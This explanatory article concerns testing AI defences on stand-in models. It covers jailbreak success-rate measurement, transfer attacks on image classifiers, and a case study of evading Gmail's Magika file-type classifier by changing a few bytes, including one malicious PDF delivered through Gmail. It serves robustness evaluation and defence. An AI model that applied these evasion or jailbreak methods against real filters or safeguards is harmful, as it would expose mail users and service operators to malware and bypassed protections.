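# Testing AI Defences on a Stand-in Instead of the Deployed System

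## What a stand-in test is and what it is meant to show

Evaluators use a stand-in test when they want to know how well an AI system withstands attack but cannot open or alter that system. They pick another model that they can train or download, add the defence being studied, attack the combination and report how often the attacks work. This figure directly describes only the substitute. Most readers want to know about the email filter, car or chatbot that people use, so every such test relies on an inference from the substitute to the deployed system.

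The *deployed system* is the product people use, including the model and its filters, preprocessing, rules and updates. A *stand-in* is a model or pipeline that the evaluator controls and uses in place of one they cannot inspect or change. Research papers also call it a surrogate, substitute or proxy. For chatbots, it is usually an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) outsiders can download, run and modify.

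### Attacks, defences and success rates

Machine-learning systems can fail on inputs that look harmless to a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces research on such failures to 2004 for spam filters and 2013 for deep neural networks for images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input deliberately altered to cause a wrong classification while a human inspector notices nothing amiss. The chatbot counterpart is the jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

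A *defence* is any change to a model or its surroundings meant to make attacks fail. Some defences sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks suspicious prompts before the chatbot reads them. Others change the model itself, such as adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. An outsider can add a filter to almost any model, but adversarial training requires control of the training run.

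The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. A lower rate means greater robustness. For classifiers, Jung and Szyller count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 180 of those, the attack success rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%.

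Successes are harder to count with chatbots. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rate is measured per goal (a harmful request that the attacker wants answered), and that the attacker may get many tries at each goal. They examined one published comparison in which a jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method had drawn 392 responses per request, while its rival had drawn only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, 50 times at a high randomness setting and without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

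### What the attacker knows and may do

A success rate means little without a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always win by replacing it with a different one, so research on image classifiers usually limits how far the altered image may differ from the original. That kind of limit makes no sense for malware, where the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like so long as it still does its damage.

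The attacker's knowledge of the model matters most for stand-in tests. With *white-box access*, the attacker sees the model's weights and internals, and can compute which small change to each pixel would push the model furthest towards an error. With *black-box access*, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to work out the same information by trial and error. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries; by 2025 NIST reported that recent attacks on classifiers typically needed fewer than 1,000.

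Security evaluators have long assumed, under Kerckhoffs' principle, that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if a replaceable secret such as a key stays hidden. Carlini and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer white-box tests. A defence that survives them will also survive black-box attackers, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

Attackers without white-box access to a model can use a *transfer attack*, in which they build the attack on another model, whose weights they hold, and replay it on the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, say that success depends on how closely the two models' boundaries between categories match, and on whether the attack exploits a general weakness or a quirk of the model it was built on.

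An *adaptive attack* is one designed for the particular defence being tested. Off-the-shelf attacks were designed for older defences, and they can fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with how secure it is. In gradient masking, for example, the defence scrambles the gradients that a white-box attacker uses to search for harmful inputs. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way, such as by a transfer attack from an undefended model. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and later re-tests of language-model defences support that judgement.

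### Why evaluators do not simply test the product

Closed weights are the most obvious obstacle to testing a deployed system directly. Without access to the weights, the evaluator cannot run white-box attacks, which are the strongest tests available, and cannot tell why an attack failed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attacks optimised on open models that initially worked on large commercial chatbots, some of which later resisted them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter, and the companies may change a model again before anyone repeats the test.

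Some defences, and even some tests, require retraining. Jung and Szyller's audit needs so much control over training that nobody outside the company that trains a commercial classifier could run it on that classifier. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled a small share of the training images, retrained the defended classifier, and checked how easily a small alteration to each mislabelled image would bring back its original label. With 1% of the training set mislabelled, a model with one standard form of adversarial training had a conventional attack success rate of 36.82%, while 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the model had learned to give their assigned wrong label flipped back. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them can't be used to correct the conventional figure, but it does suggest that this figure hides some very fragile cases.

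Queries also cost money, and Suya and colleagues note that rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion restrict them further. Some attackers get no practice queries. A malware author, for example, may be unable to query the victim's scanner before the real attempt. An evaluator who owns the stand-in faces none of these limits except the cost of computing.

Companies also forbid much of this testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", though the company may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual services prohibit reverse engineering and bypassing protective measures, and the company can suspend accounts for breaches. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model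 reads) without prior authorization. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says such terms threaten outside researchers with bans or even legal action. It adds that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. One response was a framework of authorization and legal protections for good-faith testing of AI systems, which the security company HackerOne (2026) published in January.

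These terms can also affect the quality of the stand-in, because an evaluator might want to make it a closer copy by training it on the product's answers. Anthropic prohibits training any AI model on its outputs without authorization, and OpenAI prohibits it for models intended as substitutes for its own. It is arguable whether OpenAI's wording covers a research copy that nobody sells.

Testers may also use a stand-in to avoid harming users. A successful test against a live email filter puts a malicious attachment in somebody's inbox unless the tester has arranged for a harmless one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes legal protection for outside testers who avoid harming users or disrupting the business. Both conditions are easy to meet on a stand-in, since it has no users.

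Some researchers would choose a stand-in even if companies gave them access to the deployed system. Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics should mostly study open models, because others can repeat the work on the same weights and because making even a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters robust is still an unsolved problem. They also give the main objection to their position, which is that a real attacker must also get past input filters, output detectors and monitoring of user behaviour. A bare model has none of these, and progress on it may create a false sense of security. Both points seem right, since the first is about what researchers can learn about defences in general and the second is about what anyone may conclude about a given product.

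### Three jobs for a stand-in

Papers use stand-ins for at least three different purposes, and the same success rate supports a different conclusion in each.

An evaluator who wants to know how a defence would perform on a commercial model, but cannot install it there, can install it on an open-weight model instead. Both the defence and the attack then run on this stand-in. The evaluator never tests the deployed system, so any conclusion about it depends on how closely the stand-in resembles it.

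In one kind of stand-in test, the evaluator builds attacks on a local stand-in and then replays them on the deployed system, with its real defences in place. NIST records that researchers evaded the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint in this way, by training a "shadow" model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. Each attack that succeeds in such a test is a genuine failure of the deployed system. A low success rate is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since it may only mean that the stand-in was a poor guide to it.

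Sometimes the stand-in represents an opponent's system, which the defender cannot access. A person who fears face recognition can run a photograph through a "cloaking" tool, which alters the pixels slightly so that recognition software will fail to match the face. The tool's makers tune those alterations on recognition models they can download, but the software that will scan the photograph belongs to somebody else. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective image alterations, says the cloak must defeat "the commercial API actually deployed", meaning the service that outsiders can reach only by sending it images. If the makers have worked only with stand-ins, their claim that the cloak works depends entirely on whether it transfers to the real system. The user also gets only one chance, because nobody can re-tune a photograph after posting it. The usual roles are reversed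 here, with the cloak as the defence and the recognition system as the attacker. An attack succeeds when the system identifies the face despite the cloak.

### The inference written out

The case of a defence installed on a stand-in involves the most substitutions, so it is the best one to put into symbols. Let D be the original defence and M the deployed system's model and surroundings. Let R(D,M) be the worst-case attack success rate within the threat model, by which is meant the following. Take each goal the attacker might have, ask whether any attack that the threat model permits would achieve it against D on M, and average the answers:

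R(D,M) = average over goals x of [ max over permitted attacks a of s(a,x) ]

where s(a,x) is 1 if attack a achieves goal x and 0 if it does not. For a chatbot that answers differently each time, the threat model also has to fix the number of tries.

The worst case is the right thing to measure because an attacker will look for it. Carlini and colleagues observe that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas an adversary searches for the fault deliberately. The worst case is the maximum success rate over every permitted attack, and for most practical systems nobody can compute it. A mathematical certificate, where one exists, proves that the true rate is no higher than some figure, but Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods do not scale to large systems and that language models are particularly difficult.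 The remaining option is to run attacks, each of which proves only that the true rate is at least as high as the success rate it achieved.

The evaluator in a stand-in test has something further from R(D,M) still. They have a stand-in S. They often have a *re-implementation* D′, a version of the defence that they rebuilt from its published description, because the original code is unavailable or tied to the original system. And they have the success rate r of one attack, or a handful, against D′ on S. The difference between what they want and what they have is

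R(D,M) − r = [R(D,M) − R(D,S)] + [R(D,S) − R(D′,S)] + [R(D′,S) − r]

The identity holds for any values because R(D,S) and R(D′,S) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave R(D,M) − r.

The bracket R(D,M) − R(D,S) is the *target gap*, the difference in R when the same defence is used on two different systems. It can be positive or negative. The deployed system may be harder to attack than the stand-in because it has extra filters, or easier because it accepts kinds of input that the stand-in does not.

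The *copy gap*, R(D,S) − R(D′,S), is the difference in R between the original defence and its rebuilt version on the same stand-in. This gap can also be positive or negative, since a rebuilder may omit a detail that made the original strong or quietly fix a bug that made it weak. Rebuilding is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 re-examination of published defences in which re-implementing the defences took five times longer than attacking them.

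The remaining term, R(D′,S) − r, is the *attack gap*, which measures how much better the best permitted attack does than the one the evaluator ran. It cannot be negative, because the evaluator's attack is itself permitted. The best permitted attack therefore does at least as well on each goal, and so also on average.

That argument assumes that r is the attack's true success rate on the same goals. In practice r is an estimate, because a person or a program, often another language model, has to judge whether each response counts as a success, and can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. A lenient judge could therefore push a reported figure above the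 real worst case. This measurement error is separate from the attack gap and additional to the three terms above.

Since r cannot exceed R(D′,S), a successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case for the rebuilt defence on the stand-in, but not on R(D,M), because the target and copy gaps may both be negative. A stand-in test can therefore make a product look either weaker or stronger than it is. When the evaluator replays an attack on the deployed system itself, the test uses the real defence and model, so the target and copy gaps are zero and the success rate measured there is a lower bound on R(D,M).

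### An example with invented figures

Suppose a team reports that attacks on its rebuilt defence succeed 5% of the time. Suppose also that the true worst-case rates, which nobody could know in practice, are 55% for the rebuilt defence on the stand-in, 50% for the original defence on the stand-in and 60% for the original defence on the deployed system. The target gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The copy gap is 50 − 55 = −5 points, because the rebuilt defence is slightly weaker than the original. The attack gap is 55 − 5 = 50 points. The three gaps add up to 10 − 5 + 50 = 55 points, which is the difference between the reported 5% and the true 60%.

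Nearly all of the error here comes from a weak attack. The other two rows of the table show that the same published 5% could have come about in quite different ways. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Reported r | R(D′,S) | R(D,S) | R(D,M) | Target gap | Copy gap | Attack gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 5% | 55% | 50% | 60% | +10 | −5 | +50 | +55 |
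| Unrepresentative stand-in | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | +55 | 0 | 0 | +55 |
| Errors that cancel | 5% | 40% | 30% | 5% | −25 | −10 | +35 | 0 |

A reader who sees only the 5% cannot tell which row applies. In the weak-attack case, a better attack on the same stand-in would have exposed most of the problem. With the unrepresentative stand-in, further attacks would not have helped, because the evaluator had already found the stand-in's worst case, which differs from the product's. Where the errors cancel, the published figure is exactly right for the product, even though two of the three substitutions were misleading and the attack was poor.

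Measuring each gap separately is harder than the formula makes it look, because each gap is a difference between worst cases, and experiments measure only how often particular attacks succeed. In the earlier weak-attack case, suppose someone with access to the deployed system runs one attack against the original defence on both systems, and it succeeds 20% of the time on the deployed system and 5% on the stand-in. The measured difference is 15 points, 5 more than the true target gap, because the attack fell 40 points short of the worst case on the deployed system and 45 points short on the stand-in. Two measured rates give the exact target gap only when the attack falls equally short of the worst case on both systems.

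## Gmail's file-type classifier: the real model and retrained copies

Evaluators rarely learn how far a stand-in misled them, because they would also need access to the deployed model. Gmail's file-type classifier, Magika, is an exception because Google had publicly released its weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on the real model, followed by attacks carried out as if the researchers lacked it, using copies they had trained themselves. Fratantonio and three co-authors had helped build Magika, and the Gmail team gave permission before the researchers tested anything on the live service.

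### What the classifier does

Magika is a small neural network that identifies a file's type (PDF, spreadsheet, Python code and so on) from its contents instead of its name. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. That version reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and picks one of 113 types. The team trained it on 24 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. On 1.2 million other files, its average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 99%.

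Gmail's attachment scanner can use the file-type label to refuse types that company policy forbids, such as executable programs, and to send a file to a malware scanner built for that type. Specialised scanners need too much computing power to run on every attachment, so a mislabelled malicious file may never reach the scanner that would have caught it. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to scanners for Microsoft Office documents that earlier methods would have left unscanned. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post that announced the public release, puts the combined traffic from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing at hundreds of billions of files a week. It also reports that Google's specialised document scanners examine 11% more files than they did under the previous system of handwritten rules.

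Magika's builders foresaw the problem that the later study measured. They wrote in 2024 that attackers might use the open model to find small changes to a file that make the model misclassify it, although keeping the altered file usable might be difficult.

### Attacks with the real weights

Nasr and colleagues inferred from Gmail's behaviour that, when the study began, it ran exactly the parameters Google had published for Magika. If they were right, anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to a working part of Gmail's defences.

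The researchers rebuilt the model in a different software framework, loaded the published weights and checked that the rebuilt version performed the same as the original. They assembled 1,130 test files, ten from each of the 113 types. At first they let themselves change any byte, even if that broke the file. Changing about five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. Fewer than three were enough for over half of the files, and ten for nearly all.

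Real attackers need the file to keep working, and most formats have bytes that must hold particular values. The team therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and Excel, changing only bytes that didn't affect how the file worked. The attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90% success, and with more changes it succeeded on every file. Office documents needed the most changes.

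These success rates are lower bounds, but this kind of attack probably can't do much better. When the researchers tried more candidate changes at each step, the results improved up to about 8,000 candidates and little after that.

Although the paper refers to malware, its 1,130 test files came from Magika's own test set, whose builders kept VirusTotal files only if no antivirus engine flagged them. The percentages therefore measure how easily ordinary files can be mislabelled. This probably makes little difference to Magika, which classifies files by format regardless of intent. It matters more for estimating how much malware would have reached an inbox.

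### One delivery through Gmail

Magika is only one part of Gmail's deployed system, which also applies rules based on a file's extension. Google's frequently updated *File types blocked in Gmail* lists more than 50 extensions that the service refuses. In the trial on the live service, Gmail's interface blocked a file ending in .exe before Magika could classify it. A malicious PDF that kept its .pdf extension appeared to go to the PDF scanner whatever label Magika would have given it.

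Magika's mistakes could therefore matter only for a file whose name triggered neither rule. Nasr and colleagues sent one such file, a malicious PDF with a few bytes changed, to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and the file also had to pass older type checks that look for known byte patterns. The recipient's computer then had to open a file that had no extension. Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, did so, but on other systems the victim might have had to add the extension back by hand.

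So the trial showed that such a delivery was possible, but it did not measure how often one would succeed. The 90% is an error rate for the classifier, and the rate for Gmail as a whole was presumably lower because the extension rules catch many files that Magika would mislabel. Attackers can choose their own file names, but fewer people will then manage to open the attachment. Public Magika was therefore a stand-in for Gmail even with identical weights, and the surrounding rules were one source of a target gap.

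### One retrained copy, then many

Google could have kept the production weights private and published a retrained copy. Training starts from random weights and goes through the files in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Runs with different seeds produce models with about the same accuracy but quite different weights. To test whether publishing a retrained copy would have protected Gmail, Nasr and colleagues collected about 20 million files from the same two sources that Magika's builders used, then trained copies on files from that set.

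The researchers worked out the byte changes on one copy and tested them on another, which stood in for the hidden production model. With 10 bytes changed, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. An attacker with the real weights succeeded 90% of the time with only 5 bytes changed, so working from a copy lowered the success rate at 10 bytes by at least 55 percentage points.

The drop is large given that the two models shared an architecture, a training method and a source of data. A search on a single model finds the errors that are easiest to cause, and these often depend on quirks of that model's parameters. A model trained from another seed has different quirks. The two models share only the weaknesses that the data and architecture cause in any such model, and searching one copy doesn't reveal which of its weaknesses are shared.

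With several copies, the attacker can search for a change that misleads them on average, so a quirk of any one copy has little influence. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare this to ordinary machine learning, with each stand-in as a training example and the hidden model as the unseen case. They found that the success rate on image classifiers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of stand-ins, so going from one to two helped about as much as going from 32 to 64.

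The results for Magika were similar. Adding just one more copy clearly improved the attack. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of an attack built on the target itself, and the attacker had to change fewer bytes.

Training the copies takes more time than skill. Fratantonio and colleagues needed 6 days and 21 hours to train the final Magika model on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, training fifty copies would take nearly a year on one card, or about a week on fifty. The model was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, so an attacker might be able to train each copy for less time, if such copies work as well for this purpose.

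Suppose an outside evaluator tests the original Gmail classifier with one home-made copy and reports that 10-byte changes succeed 35% of the time, when the true worst case is above 90%. The whole difference is attack gap, because the evaluator replayed the attack on the real target. Anyone could download the weights at the time, so a threat model that left them out would have been wrong for Gmail. If the weights had been secret, 35% would still have been much too low, because an attacker could have trained more copies.

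The same evaluator would probably have estimated the Gmail classifier's fragility more accurately by attacking the copy directly, without testing Gmail at all. The copy was made with nearly the same recipe as the original, and there is no obvious reason it should be much harder to fool when the attacker has its weights. A single retrained copy can be a decent guide to how fragile the target is even if attacks developed on it rarely work on the target. A reader who sees a low transfer rate from a single stand-in should therefore ask how many stand-ins the evaluator tried before concluding anything about the target.

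### Hiding more than the seed

If a new seed is not enough, a company might make its private model differ from the public one in other ways, and Nasr and colleagues tried four of them.

The researchers first varied the architecture, changing the number and size of the network's layers and keeping only designs with at least 95% test accuracy. An attack built on one model transferred less well to a target with a different design than to one with the same design. Attackers who trained many copies with varied designs regained much of the lost success, but the researchers say even this could not guarantee success against a defender with substantial computing power.

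Hidden preprocessing was a bigger obstacle. Public Magika takes its three samples from known positions in the file. The team gave the target secret positions, up to a few hundred bytes from the public ones, and varied how the 1,536 bytes were split among the samples. Changing a byte that the target never reads has no effect on its output, even if the change works on the stand-in, so attacks developed on a single stand-in succeeded much less often. When the attackers trained up to 4,096 copies with randomly chosen positions, their success rate rose above 90%. They could save some computation by sending test files to the target and using its outputs to narrow down the positions, but the attack still took more work than one against a target with standard preprocessing.

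Adversarial training protected against small changes but reduced accuracy. The team trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each model resisted changes of about the size it was trained on, but attacks that altered more bytes soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with 10-byte training and to below 90% with 15-byte training. On 100 billion files, a two-point loss would mean 2 billion more wrong labels. This is only a rough estimate for Gmail, because the test set holds equal numbers of each file type and Gmail's traffic doesn't, but its scale explains why the researchers pursued this defence no further. An attacker could also train copies in the same way.

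The fourth defence works on the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, devised it for companies that put a small version of a model on people's phones and keep the large version on a server. In their tests on 19 pairs of image classifiers, attackers who had the small model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. Their remedy, *similarity unpairing*, fine-tunes the public model to minimise

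L = (classification error) + λ × (gradient similarity)

The gradient measures how much a model's error changes when each part of the input changes. If two models have similar gradients, a change to the input that increases one model's error tends to increase the other's. The number λ sets how much weight the training gives to making the gradients differ, relative to keeping the public model accurate. In effect, the company deliberately makes its public model a bad stand-in for the private one.

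On Magika, this barely affected the public model's accuracy, and it hindered attackers who used only that model. It failed against attackers who knew the method, fine-tuned the public model several times with the same formula, and attacked all the resulting versions together. These attackers needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90%.

Three of these defences therefore looked good against one stand-in but much worse against many. In each case the attackers could roughly guess what had made the hidden model different, generate models that differed in similar ways, and search for a change that worked on all of them.

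### A secret key in the preprocessing

The defence Google deployed makes the range of possible differences too large to sample this way. It borrows from AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Each round substitutes, moves and mixes the bytes of a block in a way that depends on a secret key. Nasr and colleagues pass Magika's 1,536 input bytes through a single round, one block at a time, and train the private model on the scrambled bytes.

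Full encryption makes two nearly identical blocks look unrelated, which leaves the network with few patterns to learn. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes of the block after one full round and all sixteen after two. Accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds, and linking each block to the one before it also seriously reduced accuracy. One round reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a microsecond per file. A single round would be far too weak if an attacker could inspect the output, but here the scrambled bytes never leave Google's system.

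Others had tried keys on image models. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a way to embed keys in a network so that attacks on one copy fail on a copy with a different key. It suggests that manufacturers train their devices in several dozen families, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards did, so that one successful attack would not work on every unit sold. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) also reports that attacks transfer less between models with secret keys.

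For the test on Magika, the attackers knew the method and lacked only the key and the random details of training. They trained 512 copies, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 bytes changed, about 20% of the attacks succeeded on the target. By comparison, attacks using one ordinary retrained copy had succeeded 35% of the time with only 10 bytes changed.

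The researchers suspect that some of the remaining 20% comes from ordinary classification errors rather than transfer, because changing that many of the 1,536 bytes sometimes makes the model err even when the changes are random.

They conclude that the public release no longer gives an attacker any advantage against a model defended in this way. Hong and colleagues had proposed much the same standard, in which the defender tries to minimise the difference between an attacker's success with and without the published model. Their paper describes a perfect solution, which is to train the public model entirely separately, with different data, architecture and settings. An attacker could have done that without the company's help, so publishing the model gives the attacker no advantage, but the company has to do all its work twice. This standard measures only the harm done by publishing. A private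 model that attackers can already fool using home-made copies could easily meet the standard and still be vulnerable. The keyed Magika model did better, because attacks made using 512 home-made copies had little success against it.

It is unclear how well the method would work on other systems. Nasr and colleagues think it works here because file types differ so much that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling. On a task with subtler patterns, scrambling might reduce accuracy too much.

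### Attackers who query the target

The 20% figure covers only transfer attacks. A reader could easily mistake it for a measure of the system's overall robustness, because the abstract describes it as what "a highly resourced adversary" can achieve against the defended production model.

In an appendix, the researchers consider an attacker who works directly on the target without needing gradients, testing random byte changes and keeping those that help. This succeeds more often than transfer. They also accept that a large enough black-box search, or white-box access to the private model, would get around the defence. The key hides how the model processes a file, but an attacker who can see the model's answers has less need to know that.

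Whether anyone could do this to Gmail depends on how much an attacker can learn from the service. Someone who sends test files between their own accounts probably learns only whether Gmail delivered each one, which is much less informative than a classifier's score for each file type. Google can also suspend suspicious accounts. These obstacles make a query attack harder, but they come from the system around the classifier, and the 20% figure doesn't measure how well they work.

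The researchers also chose the 50-byte limit. They count changed bytes because this is easy to measure, but they say it does not capture an attacker's real effort. Many file formats have room for far more than 50 harmless changes, so an attacker could make more.

### What the public model now represents

Google's engineers added the keyed defence to Gmail's classifier before the paper came out, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work on the deployed system. The public and production models appeared identical when the study began but now differ by design.

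The public model has changed too. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types and was trained on over three terabytes of data, including synthetic files. The 5-byte and 13-byte results belong to the earlier model, which had 113 types, and may not hold for the newer one. *MimeLens* (2026), a paper on identifying fragments of files, uses a later public release, Magika 1.1, as a baseline for accuracy. This is an appropriate use of the public model because the comparison isn't used to draw conclusions about Gmail.

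A robustness test of the public model would be easier to misread. Google's *Magika* page on GitHub still describes the tool as routing files for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, and does not mention that Gmail's version differs from the download. Someone who attacked the current public model with full access to its weights and found it easy to fool might reasonably believe they had found a weakness in Gmail. But they would have tested a model that Gmail no longer runs, and if the keyed defence works as reported, most of their altered files would fail to fool Gmail's version. A good result for the public model would not show that Gmail is safe either, because the private model has different parameters and preprocessing. Only a test of the private model could show how it responds to an attacker who queries it.

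People who use the download in their own software are deploying the public model itself. Google counts more than a million downloads a month. A white-box test of the public model describes these users' classifier exactly if they run the same version. Their attackers can obtain the same weights, and the secret key that protects Gmail's copy does not protect theirs.

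## Image recognition: attacks built on a local model and replayed on another

The retrained copies of Magika shared an architecture and a data source with the model they stood in for. Image researchers often use stand-ins that match less closely. Many image defences clean up or distort each picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier, so the easiest stand-in for the defended system is the classifier alone. An evaluator can run a white-box attack on that classifier, save the altered pictures and feed them to the full system.

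### Attacks built without the defence

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explained why this shortcut can make a useless defence look strong. Let m be the classifier and t the cleaning step, so that the defended system labels a picture x by computing m(t(x)). An attack on the classifier alone searches for a change that makes m(x) wrong. If t removes that change, the replayed attack fails. Other changes may survive t and still mislead m, but a search that never runs t cannot target them. The defended system can therefore have as many weaknesses as the classifier alone and still withstand the replayed attack, provided the weaknesses are different.

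The starkest example from Uesato and colleagues is a denoising network that won a defence competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its designers had reported a "white-box" test, but they had built the attacks on the undefended classifier. Uesato's team repeated that test on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 2 on a 0–255 scale. The defended model still labelled 75% of the pictures correctly. When they treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and computed gradients through both, accuracy fell to 0%.

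The target and the pixel limit were the same both times, and only the model used to build the attack changed. If every wrong label counts as a success, the replayed attack had an attack gap of 75 percentage points. The runner-up in the competition, which resizes and pads each picture at random, did little better. Its designers built their strongest attack on 21 fixed versions of the resizing step, which left accuracy at 36%. When Uesato and colleagues drew a new random version at every step of the attack, accuracy dropped to about 1%.

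Adversarial training held up on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where an adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy under a white-box attack. Only 0.2% of the pictures resisted that attack but not a second one that needed no gradients. So the strength of the attacks alone does not explain why the other defences collapsed.

### Choosing the model to attack from

A year later, Carlini and colleagues recommended building transfer attacks on a stand-in as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. They also suggested trying an adversarially trained model and, if the defence adds layers to an existing model, that model without the added layers. Altered pictures transfer better when they fool several stand-ins at once or when the stand-in misclassifies them with high confidence.

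The undefended classifier is on this list even though it misled the denoiser's designers. Its inclusion is consistent with that failure because Carlini and colleagues want transfer attacks run in addition to white-box ones. If replayed attacks beat the white-box attack, the defence is probably masking its gradients, and the white-box result overstates the defence's robustness. Replayed attacks normally do worse, so the evaluator learns little when they do.

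The recommendation to try an adversarially trained source matters a good deal. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) began with 13 black-box attacks, most of them built on undefended stand-ins, and 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. Eleven fooled an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used image network, more than 40% of the time, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one.

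Those low figures are a poor measure of how fragile the defended network is. In a later comparison on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ten attacks that relied only on transfer each succeeded less than 3% of the time, while AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, succeeded 44% of the time. An evaluator with only the transfer results would have underestimated the worst-case success rate by at least 41 percentage points.

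Djilani and colleagues then varied the stand-in, using two versions of one architecture for most attacks, one undefended and the other adversarially trained. The undefended stand-in raised success rates against undefended targets by 35 points on average, while the defended stand-in raised them against defended targets by 6.4 points.

The second gain is larger in relative terms than it sounds because the success rates started close to zero. Against Swin-L, a large defended network, one attack's success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Another attack combines several stand-ins and adjusts their weights using the target's answers. Its rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% once its stand-ins included defended models, among them a smaller network from Swin-L's own makers. Even with these well-matched stand-ins, its rate was less than half that of AutoAttack, a white-box attack that succeeded on Swin-L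 about 26% of the time.

The likely reason is that defended networks respond similarly to small changes. On 1,000 pictures, the gradients of defended targets were closer in direction to those of defended stand-ins than to those of undefended stand-ins, even when the architectures were very different.

An undefended stand-in can also put defences in the wrong order. One model in *RobustBlack*, which blends a defended network with an ordinary one, ranked second in white-box tests. But replayed attacks fooled it more often than they fooled lower-ranked models, and several of the attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary half shares weaknesses with the ordinary stand-ins.

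### How much the attacker gains by knowing

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the benefit of matching on a much larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. They report error rates under attack, which include pictures the model would have got wrong anyway, so the figures here are increases over the no-attack error rate. Across 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on undefended stand-ins raised the error rate by 2.5 points on average, and attacks built on defended ones raised it by 8.1. For 17 defended ImageNet models, the increases were 1.7 and 4.0 points. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended stand-ins were more effective, adding 71.4 points compared with 19.3 for defended ones.

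The stand-ins used by Fenaux and colleagues did not need to have the same defence as the target, and the strength of the stand-in's defence did not seem to matter either. The researchers ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box attack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking and built all nine attacks on each. The correlation between a stand-in's robustness and the success of attacks built on it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the stand-in's robustness is not a significant factor, but with only ten stand-ins, correlations of that size cannot rule out a moderate effect.

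This conflicts with *RobustBlack* more in wording than in experiments. *RobustBlack* recommends matching the stand-in's level of robustness to the target's, but Djilani and colleagues compared defended stand-ins with undefended ones and did not grade the defended ones by strength.

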